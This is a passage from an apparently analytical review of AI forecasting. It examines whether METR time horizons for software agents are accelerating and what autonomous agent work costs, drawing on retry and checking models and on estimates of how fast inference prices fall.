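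Lifland and Jurkovic's main argument is that each doubling of task length requires fewer new skills than the last. Someone who can manage a one-day project may lack the planning skills for a two-day one, but someone who can manage a one-month project can probably manage a two-month one. Faster-than-exponential growth would also lead to the infinite horizon that Kwa and colleagues expect of an AI that matches human experts. Lifland and Jurkovic add that horizons doubled about twice as fast in 2024 and early 2025 as over the whole period since 2019, though they note that this rests on few models. They are also unsure whether the skills argument applies to AI, which until then had depended more on knowledge than on general reasoning.

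Lifland and Jurkovic's claim about skills in effect means that difficulty flattens out for tasks above a month, as Nguyen and Fithian found it does between 2 and 30 minutes. If each doubling of task length adds 10% less difficulty than the last, steady growth in ability produces exactly Lifland and Jurkovic's accelerating curve. Nguyen and Fithian find no such flattening between 30 minutes and 30 hours, and they have no data for tasks longer than 30 hours.

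The horizon curve could therefore bend upwards without AI progress speeding up. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, goes further and argues that nobody can say whether AI is improving exponentially or slowing down. Either claim needs a scale on which every unit represents the same amount of improvement, as every degree Celsius represents the same amount of warming, and no measure of AI capability has that property. This is a strong objection to treating the horizon as a measure of general ability. It matters less for predicting which software tasks agents will be able to do, because the length of those tasks is then of direct interest.

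Critics of the forecast have mostly pointed to missed dates. When GPT-5 came out in August 2025, tdo reported an 80% horizon of 25 minutes, up from 20 for the previous best models. β-redex, a commenter in the same thread, called this strong evidence against the accelerating line on the *AI 2027* chart, which reached four hours at the end of 2025. The line was indeed too steep, since Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, had an 80% horizon of only a little over an hour.

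That failure doesn't rule out acceleration in general, or even the central values in the table. For eleven months after March 2025, those values give an 80% horizon of about 95 minutes if doubling times shrink and 81 minutes if they stay constant. Opus 4.6's horizon was somewhat shorter than both, and the two predictions differ by far less than the uncertainty in any single measurement. The curves separate clearly only after several more doublings.

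In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compares the scenario with data on AI performance in research at OpenAI and Google, and finds that the scenario's 80% time horizons are more than 110 times too long. Most of this gap probably comes from the difference between clean test tasks and messy real work. But Naam also finds that the horizon inside OpenAI grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the scenario implied, which is directly relevant to the shape of the curve.

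Lifland revised the forecast in May 2025 after criticism from Peter Johnson. In the new version, the chance of acceleration starts lower and rises as horizons get longer, which fits the argument about skills better than a fixed chance does. The new version also treats the rate at which doubling times shrink as uncertain. These two changes delayed the median date in the forecast based on time horizons by about five months and one month, respectively. A more careful treatment of diminishing returns in software research added another 13 months. In all, the median moved from August 2027 to February 2029.

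Epoch AI has made the most direct comparison of possible shapes. It fitted eight curves to the earlier data on each of four measures and tested how well they predicted later models, mainly those from the following six months. The curves ranged from a constant rate of progress to a hyperbola, which becomes infinite on a definite date. On three of the measures, including METR's time horizons, separate trends for reasoning models and other models gave the best predictions. Epoch used the logarithm of the time horizons, so the two trends for that measure are exponentials. Reasoning models started with a jump and then improved two to three times as fast as other models.

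A single change in the growth rate in 2024 thus explains the speed-up at least as well as continuously shrinking doubling times. The two explanations give very different forecasts for 2030, because the doubling time stays constant after a single change, while continuous shrinking eventually makes the time horizon infinite. However, several of the accelerating curves predicted nearly as well, and Epoch concludes that it cannot determine the growth rate precisely.

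### Was the speed-up since 2024 temporary?

If growth in time horizons changed pace once, it could change back. Much of reasoning models' ability comes from reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success. Companies also began letting models use far more inference compute on each problem. In early 2026, some observers argued that both changes had given time horizons a boost that could not last.

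The argument depends on reinforcement learning having started as a small share of training compute. Suppose it uses 1% of the compute needed to train a model. A company can multiply it by ten and increase total training compute by only about 9%. If the company multiplies it by ten again, reinforcement learning uses as much compute as all the original training did, and the total has roughly doubled. Any further tenfold increase requires far more total compute, so reinforcement learning can then grow only about as fast as that total. On this reasoning, doubling times should return to about seven months in 2026 or 2027, with time horizons still above the old trend but no longer pulling further ahead of it.

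The timing of the speed-up fits this explanation. Epoch AI dates a 90% acceleration in its own index, which combines many tests, to April 2024, and a 40% acceleration in METR's horizons to October 2024. Reasoning models appeared, and companies turned to reinforcement learning, at around the same time. Inference also shows signs of limits. Fogelson and colleagues note that extra inference compute has so far brought sharply diminishing returns on METR's tasks.

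However, spending on reinforcement learning is less closely tied to longer horizons than the argument requires. ryan_greenblatt had seen reasonably strong arguments that greatly expanded reinforcement learning could bring eight-hour horizons by August 2025. Companies did expand it, but there were no very large jumps in progress, and GPT-5 reached 2 hours 17 minutes. If huge increases in this training sped up growth only moderately, ending them might also slow growth only moderately.

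METR's November 2026 update is the best test so far of the predicted return to seven-month doublings. METR found a doubling time of 3.6 months, about half that, so the return had not happened on checkable tasks by then. The horizons themselves are less conclusive because the task suite changed. Starting from Claude Opus 4.5, a year of seven-month doublings would have given about 17.5 hours, and the faster pace would have given 54. METR measured 27 hours, which is proportionally slightly closer to the slower pace, but the change of tasks makes this comparison unreliable. The measured doubling time is better evidence, although it would reveal a recent slowdown only after a delay if it was estimated from several years of models.

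The 2026 version of the prediction therefore looks wrong, and the 2027 version is still open. Reinforcement learning may also have stopped providing extra growth just as another source of growth replaced it. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises a METR assessment which found that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed since October 2025, probably mostly because AI was doing some of the research. If so, the boost from reinforcement learning could fade without any visible slowdown in time horizons, and the trend would depend on how long the new source of growth lasts.

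## What does an hour of autonomous software work cost?

Some of the growth in time horizons came from letting models use more inference compute on each task, so an agent can become more capable and worse value for money at the same time. If the cost of a run triples whenever the horizon doubles, the agent will eventually cost more than the person it could replace, and employers will adopt it later than METR's trend suggests.

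Hourly cost is the cost of an agent's run on a task divided by the hours a skilled human would need for that task. The cost ratio is the cost of the run divided by what the human would be paid for the whole task. If a run costs $12 and the task takes a person four hours at $120 an hour, the hourly cost is $3 and the cost ratio is 2.5%, regardless of how long the agent ran.

### Reading costs off METR's chart

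METR's total spending on a model is a poor guide to these costs. METR wants to know the best a model can do, so it often keeps paying long after performance has stopped improving. In December 2025 Ord instead used a chart that METR had published with its evaluation of GPT-5. The chart shows how each model's 50% horizon rises as its budget per task increases, with both spending and horizon on logarithmic scales.

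On such a chart, every line of constant hourly cost is a straight diagonal. A one-hour horizon for $10, two hours for $20 and ten hours for $100 all fall on the $10-per-hour line, and cheaper lines lie further to the left. For each model, Ord drew the cheapest line that its curve touches. Where they touch, the model delivers the most human-hours per dollar. Doubling the spending more than doubles the horizon below that point and less than doubles it above. Ord also marked a saturation point further along each curve, where 10% more spending lengthens the horizon by only 1%. He admits that this threshold is arbitrary, but it roughly matches where the curves start to look flat.

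The models' lowest hourly costs ranged from 40 cents, for Grok 4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, to $40, for o3, compared with $120 for a human software engineer. Hourly costs were far higher at longer horizons. Grok 4 cost $13 an hour at the start of its final plateau, and o3 cost $350 an hour at its full horizon of an hour and a half. GPT-5 went from $13 an hour on tasks of about 45 minutes to $120 an hour on two-hour tasks. Its budget per task rose from about $10 to $240, or about 25 times as much money for a horizon less than three times as long.

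Ord found that models with longer horizons tended to have higher hourly costs, both at their cheapest points and at saturation. He took this as moderate evidence that hourly costs are rising exponentially and that unsustainable spending drives part of METR's trend. If so, the first agents to reach a given horizon will be too expensive for most uses, and practical use will fall further and further behind the trend.

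The price data are the weakest part of this evidence, as Ord suspected. METR estimated the costs of o3 and GPT-5 using the prices of o1, an older and unusually expensive model. Ord thought correct prices might make the OpenAI models several times cheaper, and he warned against relying on the finding that they cost as much as people. He also had data on only a handful of models, and he compared costs with time horizons, not release dates.

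### Counting tokens instead

A 2026 reanalysis of METR's records of individual runs, posted on LessWrong, reached the opposite conclusion. It multiplied the tokens in each run by the model's price and compared the result with the cost of a person doing the same task. For each model, it took the median ratio over successful runs on tasks close to the model's 50% horizon. The leading models of the time cost about 3% as much as a person, or $3.60 an hour for work that a person does at $120 an hour. This ratio had not risen as horizons grew from minutes to hours, which suggests that runs have become more expensive because the tasks are longer.

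The same data give a horizon under a spending cap:

chance of an affordable success = chance of success × chance that a success stays under the cap

The capped horizon is the longest task for which this product is at least 50%. For models released since 2024, it doubled every 3.0 to 3.3 months, whether spending was unlimited or capped at a quarter, an eighth or 1/32 of human pay. If human pay is $120 an hour, the tightest cap is $3.75 an hour. Tight caps shorten the horizon somewhat and exclude some models, but enough cheap models remain that the horizon still doubles about as quickly. The 80% horizon grew about as fast, doubling every 2.8 to 3.1 months.

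The two analyses disagree mainly because Ord divided the budget for a task by the 50% horizon. The budget is a limit that most runs never reach. The horizon comes from a curve fitted to tasks of every length, so successes on much longer tasks help to raise it. A model therefore reaches its plateau only if the budget covers those long tasks.

Suppose a hypothetical agent solves one-hour tasks for $2 and some four-hour tasks for $10, and needs a $10 budget to reach its full horizon of 1.6 hours. Ord's method gives $6.25 an hour, although no task cost more than $2.50 an hour. The effect is larger for GPT-5. Its successes on tasks of one to two hours cost a median of $1.29, but Ord's method needs a budget of more than $10 to produce a horizon in that range. As the budget rose above $10, most of the growth in GPT-5's horizon came from tasks of 4 to 16 hours. The reanalysis applied a version of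 Ord's method to its own data and got hourly costs 9 to 64 times as high as the median cost of successes.

This explanation is convincing, and it makes Ord's figures a poor estimate of what an ordinary task costs, though they still measure diminishing returns. Past Ord's saturation point, multiplying the budget by ten lengthens the time horizon by about a quarter at most. At a cost ratio of 3%, spending on an agent could rise to 30 times as much before it cost as much as a person, but for models with curves like these, the extra money would buy very little. Newer models may do better, since the UK AI Security Institute has found that they gain more from extra inference compute than older ones did.

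The 3% figure also covers only successful runs, and at any given length agents probably succeed on the cheaper tasks. Including failed runs raised the ratio for o1-preview, o1 and o3, which spend heavily on failed runs, but changed it little for most other models. The figure is also a median, and a few very expensive runs can raise the total a company pays without changing the median.

The prices are estimates as well. METR's data give one token count per run, without separating the tokens a model reads from those it writes, which cost several times as much. The reanalysis averaged the two prices, as if agents read and wrote equal amounts. It took most prices from OpenRouter, a service that sells access to many companies' models, where Claude 3.5 Sonnet costs twice what Anthropic charges. METR also used different scaffolds for different models, which affects how many tokens they use. An error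 that applies equally to every model doesn't change the trend, so the absence of an upward trend is better supported than the 3% figure. Differences between scaffolds could hide a trend only if they changed costs many times over.

### What a success costs when some attempts fail

An employer has to pay for the failures too. In Ord's half-life model, the success rate on a task of length t is 2^(−t/h), with h as the half-life. Suppose that each new attempt is independent of the last and that tests show for free whether it worked. The agent then needs 2^(t/h) attempts on average. If an attempt costs c for each human-hour of the task, and a human earns w an hour:

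cost of a success = c × t × 2^(t / h)

cost of a human = w × t

The two are equal when 2^(t/h) = w/c, which gives

break-even task length = h × log2(w / c)

The logarithm counts how many times the agent's price could double before it reached human pay. Halving the price therefore adds just one half-life to the break-even length, while doubling the half-life doubles it. With a human at $120 an hour:

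| Agent's cost per human-hour | Break-even with a 5-hour half-life | Break-even with a 10-hour half-life |
|---|---|---|
| $60 | 5 hours | 10 hours |
| $30 | 10 hours | 20 hours |
| $15 | 15 hours | 30 hours |
| $7.50 | 20 hours | 40 hours |
| $3.75 | 25 hours | 50 hours |

Doubling the half-life is worth as much as an eightfold price cut for an agent that costs $15, and as much as a 32-fold cut for one that costs $3.75.

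*Agent Economics* (Stakenborg, 2026) builds a fuller version of this model. It assumes 22 cents for each step the agent takes, 80 steps per human-hour, a half-life of five hours and a human at $150 an hour. The cost per step rises on longer tasks because the agent has more to reread. The agent breaks even with the human on tasks of 12 to 16 hours, and its cost rises steeply beyond that. A two-week task would need 65,536 attempts and cost $124 million, against $12,000 for a person. Stakenborg concludes that only a longer half-life, not cheaper inference, can make agents viable for long tasks.

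The explosion depends on the failure rate being constant, which Ord no longer believes. The table applies Hamilton's formula to Stakenborg's prices. In this formula the failure rate falls as a task goes on, and the table uses k = 0.6, the typical value for AI agents. The table leaves out the cost of human oversight.

| Task | One attempt | Cost of a success, constant failure rate | Cost of a success, k = 0.6 | Human |
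|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 hours | $167 | $507 | $419 | $1,200 |
| 16 hours | $352 | $3,235 | $1,417 | $2,400 |
| 40 hours | $950 | $243,000 | $10,600 | $6,000 |
| 80 hours | $1,901 | $125 million | $73,700 | $12,000 |

The two-week task now costs about six times as much as a person instead of 10,000 times. Price cuts also raise the break-even length more. That length becomes h × (log2(w/c))^(1/k), so an agent priced at an eighth of human pay breaks even at 6.2 half-lives, and halving its price raises that to 10.1.

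Splitting a long task into short ones, where possible, helps even more. Stakenborg estimates that dividing a 24-hour task into four to eight pieces cuts the cost from 4.3 times human pay to between one and two times. By the model's own numbers, the cost could be lower still, since twelve two-hour pieces at about $94 each, plus $15 for each of 11 handovers, come to $1,290, or 36% of the $3,600 a person would cost. However, much long work doesn't divide cleanly. An agent working on the seventh piece has none of the findings from the first six unless someone passes them on, and decisions about a system's overall design affect every piece.

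### When retrying doesn't help

All of these calculations assume that a new attempt has the same chance of success as the last one. METR's results for GPT-5 contradict this, because the model failed every attempt at about a third of the tasks near its horizon. If each run had an independent 50% chance of success, the six runs that METR now makes of each task would all fail on only one task in 64.

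The difference matters a great deal to an employer. Suppose each attempt costs 3% of what a person would be paid for the task, free tests show whether it worked, and a person does whatever the agent can't. In the "thirds" columns below, which are based on GPT-5's results, the agent always solves a third of the tasks, never solves another third, and has a 50% chance of solving each remaining task on each attempt.

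| Attempts allowed | Solved, independent retries | Solved, thirds | Total cost, independent retries | Total cost, thirds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 53% of human pay | 53% of human pay |
| 2 | 75% | 58% | 30% | 46% |
| 4 | 94% | 65% | 12% | 42% |

Under the pattern METR found, four attempts remove a little over half of the wage bill, compared with nearly nine-tenths if retries were independent. A fifth attempt under METR's pattern would cost slightly more than it saves. About four-fifths of the cost that remains after four attempts is pay for people who do the tasks the agent can never do, and cheaper inference would not reduce that pay.

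An agent with a 10% chance of completing a task will fail six times in a row more than half the time, so six failures don't prove that the task is impossible. The agent may therefore be able to complete some of the hopeless third if it keeps trying, at an average of ten attempts per success, which would cost 30% of human pay. That would save money if the employer knew which tasks to keep retrying.

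METR's pattern also casts doubt on the lower costs in the k = 0.6 column. At that value, an agent has a 9% success rate on tasks eight times as long as its horizon. This could mean that each such task takes about 11 attempts on average. It could also mean that the agent reliably does about one in 11 of these tasks and can never do the others, in which case retrying wastes money.

### Checking and repair

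Tests rarely settle everything an employer cares about, so someone usually has to read the work. Stakenborg sets this cost at 15% of what a human would earn on the task, up to a limit of four hours' work, and charges it once per success. If a person also has to check the failed attempts, the cost is higher and the break-even length changes to

h × log2(w / (c + 0.15w))

This ignores the four-hour limit. Checking costs $18 for every human-hour of the task, which lowers the break-even length from five half-lives to about two and a half for an agent that costs $3.75 an hour against a human at $120. With checking included, halving the agent's price adds only an eighth of a half-life, and even a free agent would break even at 2.7 half-lives. This helps to explain why agents caught on first in programming, where tests do much of the checking.

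The cost of repairing failed attempts matters as much as the cost of checking. An eight-hour task might cost $960 in wages, while an agent's attempt costs $30, checking it costs $144, and the attempt fails half the time. If a person has to start again after each failure, the average cost is $654. If the failed attempt is good enough for a person to finish the job in four hours, the average is $414. Usable failures would save $240 per task, eight times the $30 the employer would save if the AI were free. Stakenborg lists such partial successes among the things the model leaves out.

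Human intervention during an agent's run also adds to the cost. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) describes how the company's own researchers use coding agents. Over the previous six months, more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention. At a cost ratio of 3%, an agent's run on an eight-hour task costs about $29. One 15-minute intervention by someone paid $120 an hour adds $30, which roughly doubles the total cost.

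### Two published bills

In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Anthropic researcher Carlini describes having 16 agents write a C compiler from scratch without active human intervention. The work took nearly 2,000 sessions and cost $20,000 at API prices, the list prices that outside developers pay. The resulting 100,000-line compiler can build Linux for three types of processor.

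At $120 an hour, $20,000 pays for 167 hours of a person's work, or about one working month, so the agents were cheaper if a person would have needed longer. Cotra puts projects of this kind at weeks or months of one person's work. At six months, or 1,000 hours, the agents would have cost 17% as much as the person. But a good engineer would have produced something better. According to teaching slides from UT Austin, the code is below expert quality, and the programs it compiles run less efficiently than those from GCC, a standard free compiler, even with GCC's optimisation turned off. The $20,000 also leaves out Carlini's own time, and nobody publishes the bills for most failed projects.

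The slides also give token counts, which are relevant to the 3% estimate. The agents read 2 billion tokens and wrote 140 million, a ratio of about 14 to 1. At Anthropic's prices for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, $3 per million tokens read and $15 per million written, an equal split would average $9 per million, while the compiler's mix averages $3.79. If METR's runs had a similar mix, the LessWrong reanalysis overstated their costs more than twofold. However, its estimates roughly matched the exact costs METR had recorded for a few tasks.

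According to OpenAI, its median researcher was using more than $600 of inference a day at API prices in mid-August 2026, and the top tenth were using more than $7,000. After OpenAI published a follow-up report in November, The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reported that the median had reached $2,400 a day by October, equal to 20 hours of an engineer's time at $120 an hour. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported that the heaviest users reached $23,000 a day. The median's fourfold rise in about two months fits Emberson's note for Epoch AI, *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*.

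These bills are hard to reconcile with a cost ratio of 3%. At $3.60 an hour, $2,400 a day would buy 667 hours, or 83 working days, of successful human-equivalent work each day. OpenAI's agents ran for an average of 5.7 eight-hour days per researcher per day, so to do that much they would have had to work about 15 times as fast as people and never fail. METR says only that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. Much of the money must therefore go on failed runs, on work that nobody would have paid a person to do, or on tasks that cost far more than METR's.

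Dividing the $2,400 bill by the running time gives about $53 per hour of agent running time. The true figure is probably higher, because the running time is an average over all researchers while the bill is a median, and a few people spend many times the median. If agents do in one hour what takes a person three, $53 comes to about $18 per hour of human work, which is five times the LessWrong estimate but well below an engineer's pay. Counting failures and the researchers' own time would raise that cost.

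OpenAI doesn't pay list prices for its own models, so its researchers may use agents for work that wouldn't be worth $2,400 a day to a customer. The researchers do seem to value the agents highly. In a survey of 101 people, the median respondent would hypothetically give up 40% of their team's headcount in exchange for three months of access to the best agents.

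## How fast does the price of a given capability fall, and why do the largest bills rise?

OpenAI's median bill rose fourfold in about two months, while by most measures AI was getting cheaper. Both can be true because "the price of AI" can mean three different things. The price per token is what a company charges for each unit of text. The price at fixed capability is the least anyone has to pay to reach a given test score, using whichever model does it most cheaply. The frontier bill is the cost of running the best model of the day, however well it scores. All three depend on the same sum:

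cost of a run = tokens used × price per token

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) gives an example where the price per token rose while the price at fixed capability fell. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to solve 27% of FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems. In December, GPT-5.2 reached the same score with about 5 million. The number of tokens fell to less than an eighth but the total cost only to roughly a third, so each token must have cost nearly three times as much.

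For a forecast to 2030, the cost of running the most capable agents helps estimate what new abilities will cost when they first appear. How fast the price of a given capability falls helps estimate how soon those abilities will become cheap. The price per token alone is a poor basis for either estimate.

### The fall at a fixed score

Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Progress*, collected archived price lists from April 2024 to November 2025. For each model they took the lowest price on offer and multiplied it by the number of tokens the model had used on a test. They did this for three tests: GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice exam in PhD-level science; a mock version of AIME, a school mathematics competition; and SWE-bench Verified, in which models fix real bugs in open-source software. For each test they then fitted

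log(cost of running the test) = a + b × score + c × date

The score is on a logit scale, so a gain from 90% to 95% counts for more than a gain from 50% to 55%. The coefficient c gives the change in price at a fixed score. The main estimates exclude any model with a lower score and a higher price than an earlier one, since a sensible buyer would not choose it.

| Test | Price points used | Price divided by, each year | 90% interval |
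|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 53 | 5.3 | 2.4 to 11.5 |
| Mock AIME | 42 | 11.7 | 5.3 to 25.9 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 13 | 4.7 | 0.7 to 32 |

Gundlach and colleagues summarise this as a fall of 5 to 10 times a year. The software estimate matters most for coding agents, but it is by far the weakest. It relies on SWE-bench Verified, which had only 21 price points from 19 models, and 13 remained after the filter. The interval runs from a 32-fold fall to a price rise of nearly half. Using all 21 points lowers the estimated fall to 1.6 times a year. The range of 5 to 10 comes mostly from science and maths exams, even when it is applied to software agents.

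The rate also depends on the level of performance. Prices fell 31-fold a year among models in the highest band of GPQA Diamond scores, compared with 1.7-fold in the lowest band.

### Why estimates run from 1.7 to 900 times a year

The best-known figures are much higher. In 2025 Cottier and colleagues at Epoch AI found that the price of a fixed score fell by a factor of 9 to 900 per year, with a median of 50. Each time a model set a new record on one of six tests, they tracked the cheapest model that could match it and fitted a constant rate of decline to those prices.

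The analysis used 36 prices in total and as few as four for a single trend. The 900-fold rate is for matching GPT-4o's score on GPQA Diamond. That cost $7.50 per million tokens in May 2024 and 12 cents in December, when Phi 4, a small Microsoft model, exactly equalled the score. The price therefore fell 60-fold in seven months, and the 900-fold rate assumes that the same pace would have lasted a full year. The slowest trends, at about ninefold a year, include the price of matching GPT-3.5 Turbo on a programming test, which was tracked for 18 months.

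Cottier and colleagues also compared prices per token and left out reasoning models, which can be cheap per token but expensive per answer. Gundlach and colleagues give this as one reason their own figures are lower, and add that they covered a later period and nearly ten times as many models per test. Differences in token use probably explain little of the gap, because Cottier and colleagues found similar declines when they checked the full cost of running some of the tests. The largest difference was between a 200-fold annual decline in full cost and a 400-fold decline in price per token. By February 2026, Epoch AI itself estimated that prices were falling very roughly 5- to 10-fold a year.

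Its newest estimate is a little higher. *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026) finds that the cost of a given score has fallen 13-fold a year since 2023, across five tests of maths, science and games of skill. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) finds that this decline slows over time, from 75-fold a year when a model first reaches a score to 4.7-fold a year two years later. This helps to explain the very high figures from 2025, many of which covered the first months after a record. It also explains cases like GPQA Diamond, where the cost of a 75% score fell from 30 cents a question in January 2025 to 0.04 cents in under 18 months.

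*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) reports a much slower decline. After adjusting for capability, list prices per token fell by about 40% a year, or a factor of 1.7, between January 2025 and July 2026. Zhu measured the typical price across the whole market, including models that are poor value, whereas Epoch AI followed only the cheapest model at each capability level. Individual models' prices hardly changed, so the decline came from better models launching at similar prices. Half of it occurred in two months, February and September 2025.

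An employer can switch to the cheapest model that does the job, so Epoch AI's approach is more relevant here. But it relies on test scores to show which models can do the job. Zhu found signs that training data had included questions from six of the nine tests that could be checked. Dropping those tests barely changed the ranking of models, but under two of three ways of handling measurement error, it roughly halved the part of the price decline that comes from better models. Some cheap models may therefore match expensive ones on the tests but do worse at work.

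Zhu also looked for a decline in the price per completed task but could not establish one. This is weak evidence against a decline, because Zhu had token counts from only one date, in mid-2026, and had to apply them to every earlier month. The counts also covered only 14 of the 87 models on Epoch AI's cost frontier.

For software agents, it seems sensible to assume that the price of a given capability falls by a factor of 3 to 10 each year, though nobody has yet measured this well on long software tasks.

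### Where the savings come from

Gundlach and colleagues split the decline into three parts using open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Many companies compete to sell access to the same open-weight model, so its price should stay close to the cost of running it. If prices fall faster when closed models are included, shrinking profit margins probably account for the difference. The cost of a given amount of chip performance falls about 30% a year, which is a factor of 1.43. Gundlach and colleagues attribute the rest to algorithmic progress. The factors multiply:

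| Test | Algorithmic progress | Cheaper hardware | Competition | Total per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 3.2 | 1.43 | 1.15 | 5.3 |
| Mock AIME | 3.3 | 1.43 | 2.5 | 11.7 |

The figure of about 3 for algorithmic progress is what remains after removing the estimated effects of hardware and competition, so it includes anything those estimates miss. It also depends on counting only models that were good value. Across all open-weight models, the price of a given GPQA Diamond score fell by a factor of only 1.2 a year, which is less than cheaper hardware alone would produce.

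Several techniques contribute to the algorithmic part of the price decline. One is distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on the worked answers of a large one. Another is the mixture of experts, a model divided into many sub-networks that uses only a few of them for each token. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) gives the example of a DeepSeek model that uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) at a time, which cuts the calculation per token 18-fold. The cost falls by less, because the whole model must still be held in memory and directing each token to the right sub-networks adds costs.

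Developers also train models to reason more briefly, as Anthropic did between Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Sonnet 4. They have found faster ways to run the same model too, such as speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts several tokens and the large model checks them all at once.

Competition can cut prices suddenly. OpenAI charged $15 per million input tokens for o1, its first full reasoning model, and in early 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek offered its own reasoning model, R1, for 55 cents. OpenAI probably had plenty of room to cut o1's price, but R1 may also have been cheaper to run, so the gap doesn't establish Du's conclusion that the high price of reasoning models reflected market power and not cost. Large price gaps can also persist. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer et al., 2025) found that open models cost 90% less than closed models of the same measured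 intelligence.

### Why the best models cost more to run

Over the same period, the cost of running the record-holding model on these tests rose by a factor of 3 to 18 each year, according to Gundlach and colleagues. A single run of SWE-bench Verified now costs thousands of dollars for some models. OpenAI spent about $3,000 per task when it ran o3 at high effort on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles.

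Bills rise when the next improvement needs more computation than falling prices can offset. If the price of inference falls tenfold but a slightly better score takes a hundred times as much inference, the bill for the best score still rises tenfold.

Some measured progress therefore comes from spending more. On GPQA Diamond, scores improved only about half as fast when Gundlach and colleagues held the cost of running the test constant. The difference was much smaller on the other two tests, at 19% for SWE-bench Verified and 15% for the mock AIME. They suggest that reinforcement learning has improved coding and maths without directly raising inference costs. This would be good news for software agents, but the coding result again comes from only 13 price points.

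Bills also rise because agents take on longer tasks. If the cost ratio on METR's tasks held steady, the longest runs would cost ten times as much after a year at the November pace.

List prices at the top of the market have not come down much either. In March 2026 Du found prices ranging from 1 cent to $150 per million input tokens across 318 models. Prices had halved about every 1.1 years for cheap models and every 1.55 years for mid-priced ones, but showed no clear trend for the most expensive. Du groups models partly by price, which hides some of the decline because a flagship that becomes cheap enough leaves its group. Still, GPT-4 cost $30 per million input tokens in 2023, and the most expensive model on the 2026 list, OpenAI's o1-pro, cost five times that.

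Computing capacity is also scarce. The capacity of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from about sixfold in 2023, according to Epoch AI (2026). Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that Anthropic's spending on compute is growing faster, at fourfold a year, and came to nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Epoch AI also notes that demand for AI chips still exceeds supply. Companies therefore have to compete for capacity, which probably keeps the cost of running their models high.

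Scarcity might also explain why Zhu's index did not fall between January and July 2026. Zhu does not test that explanation, and seven months is a short time for an index that moves in jumps. The uncertainty range is also wide, from a 17% fall to a 32% rise.

The most expensive models could eventually stop being worth the money. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson argue in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (2025) that extra compute brings smaller and smaller gains, so cheap models will catch up with the best. Their analysis implies that a tenfold fall in inference costs lets someone on a fixed budget run a model ten times as large, which would have taken about a hundred times as much compute to train. By 2025, models priced between 50 cents and a dollar per million tokens had come much closer to the best scores on a test of general knowledge.

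This argument is weakest for long software tasks. It assumes that models learn to predict a fixed body of text, and Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson are unsure whether it holds for reinforcement learning, which has driven much of the progress in agents. They also find that the best models keep their lead longer on tasks that need several correct answers in a row.

### From possible to affordable

Suppose that an agent can do a task for the first time, but at R times what a person would be paid, and that the price of this capability falls by a factor of f every year. After t years the agent costs R / f^t times human pay. It costs the same as a person when f^t equals R, so

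wait = ln R / ln f years

| Price divided by, each year | Wait if the agent first costs 3 times human pay | Wait if it first costs 10 times human pay |
|---|---|---|
| 1.7 (Zhu's estimate) | 25 months | 52 months |
| 3 | 12 months | 25 months |
| 10 | 6 months | 12 months |

In a hypothetical example from Epoch AI, copying the web interface of a complex economic model costs $50,000 with the first AI able to do it. If a person would do it for $5,000, then R, the ratio of the AI's price to the person's, is 10. AI would match the person's price after a year if AI prices fell tenfold a year, and after 17 months if they fell fivefold a year.

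Most successful runs in METR's data already cost far less than a person would, so the formula matters mainly for work at the edge of what agents can do, where they need many attempts or very large budgets. If the failure rate falls during the task, the 80-hour task priced earlier from Stakenborg's figures would cost about six times as much with an agent as with a person. Cheaper inference alone would close that gap in 9 months if prices fell tenfold a year, or in 20 months if they fell threefold. The gap would close sooner if agents also became more reliable.

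The wait could also be shorter because prices fall fastest just after a capability appears. At the initial rate that Roodman and Bye report, a tenfold gap would close in about six months. But an employer who also has to check the work needs the agent to cost less than human pay. If it must cost a tenth as much, 10R replaces R in the formula, and the wait grows from one year to two when R and f are both 10.

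If the wait stays constant, the affordable time horizon grows as fast as the horizon of the best agents. If every new task length first cost ten times human pay and prices fell tenfold a year, affordable agents would stay one year behind the best ones. At the November pace, their horizon would be a tenth as long but would double just as often. They would fall further behind only if R kept rising, which is what Ord feared. If R doubled every year, the wait would grow by 3.6 months a year with prices falling tenfold annually, and by 7.6 months with prices falling threefold.

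### What could end the decline before 2030

Savings from competition are the most certain to run out, because profit margins can shrink only so far. Without them, prices on the mock AIME would have fallen 4.7-fold a year instead of 11.7-fold. Commenting on Roodman and Bye's article, Nils Lehr points out that investors have been covering large losses at AI companies, so part of the decline may be a subsidy to users. Some prices could rise if investors stopped paying for it.

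Distillation may also have a limit. Epoch AI expects that models below some size cannot be good general agents, however well developers train them. Heavily distilled models also seem more brittle, and they do unusually well on tests. An agent on a long task meets many situations that no test covers, so the price of reliable work on long tasks may fall more slowly than the price of a given test score. A continuing chip shortage would slow the price decline for all models, because companies with more customers than capacity have little reason to cut prices.

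Cheaper hardware is the steadiest source of savings, but it is slow. If a capability first appears at the start of 2027 at ten times the cost of human pay, its cost would match human pay in about 19 months, in the summer of 2028, provided hardware improves at its past rate and algorithmic progress continues at threefold a year. With hardware improvements alone, it would take until the middle of 2033.

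## Can computing power keep growing to 2030, and what would a slowdown do?

Better chips account for only part of the growth in training compute. The compute used to train leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, while chip performance per dollar has grown about 1.5-fold a year since 2023. Most of the rest has come from running more chips for longer, which takes money, electricity and factory capacity. If any of these runs short before 2030, time horizons will probably grow more slowly.

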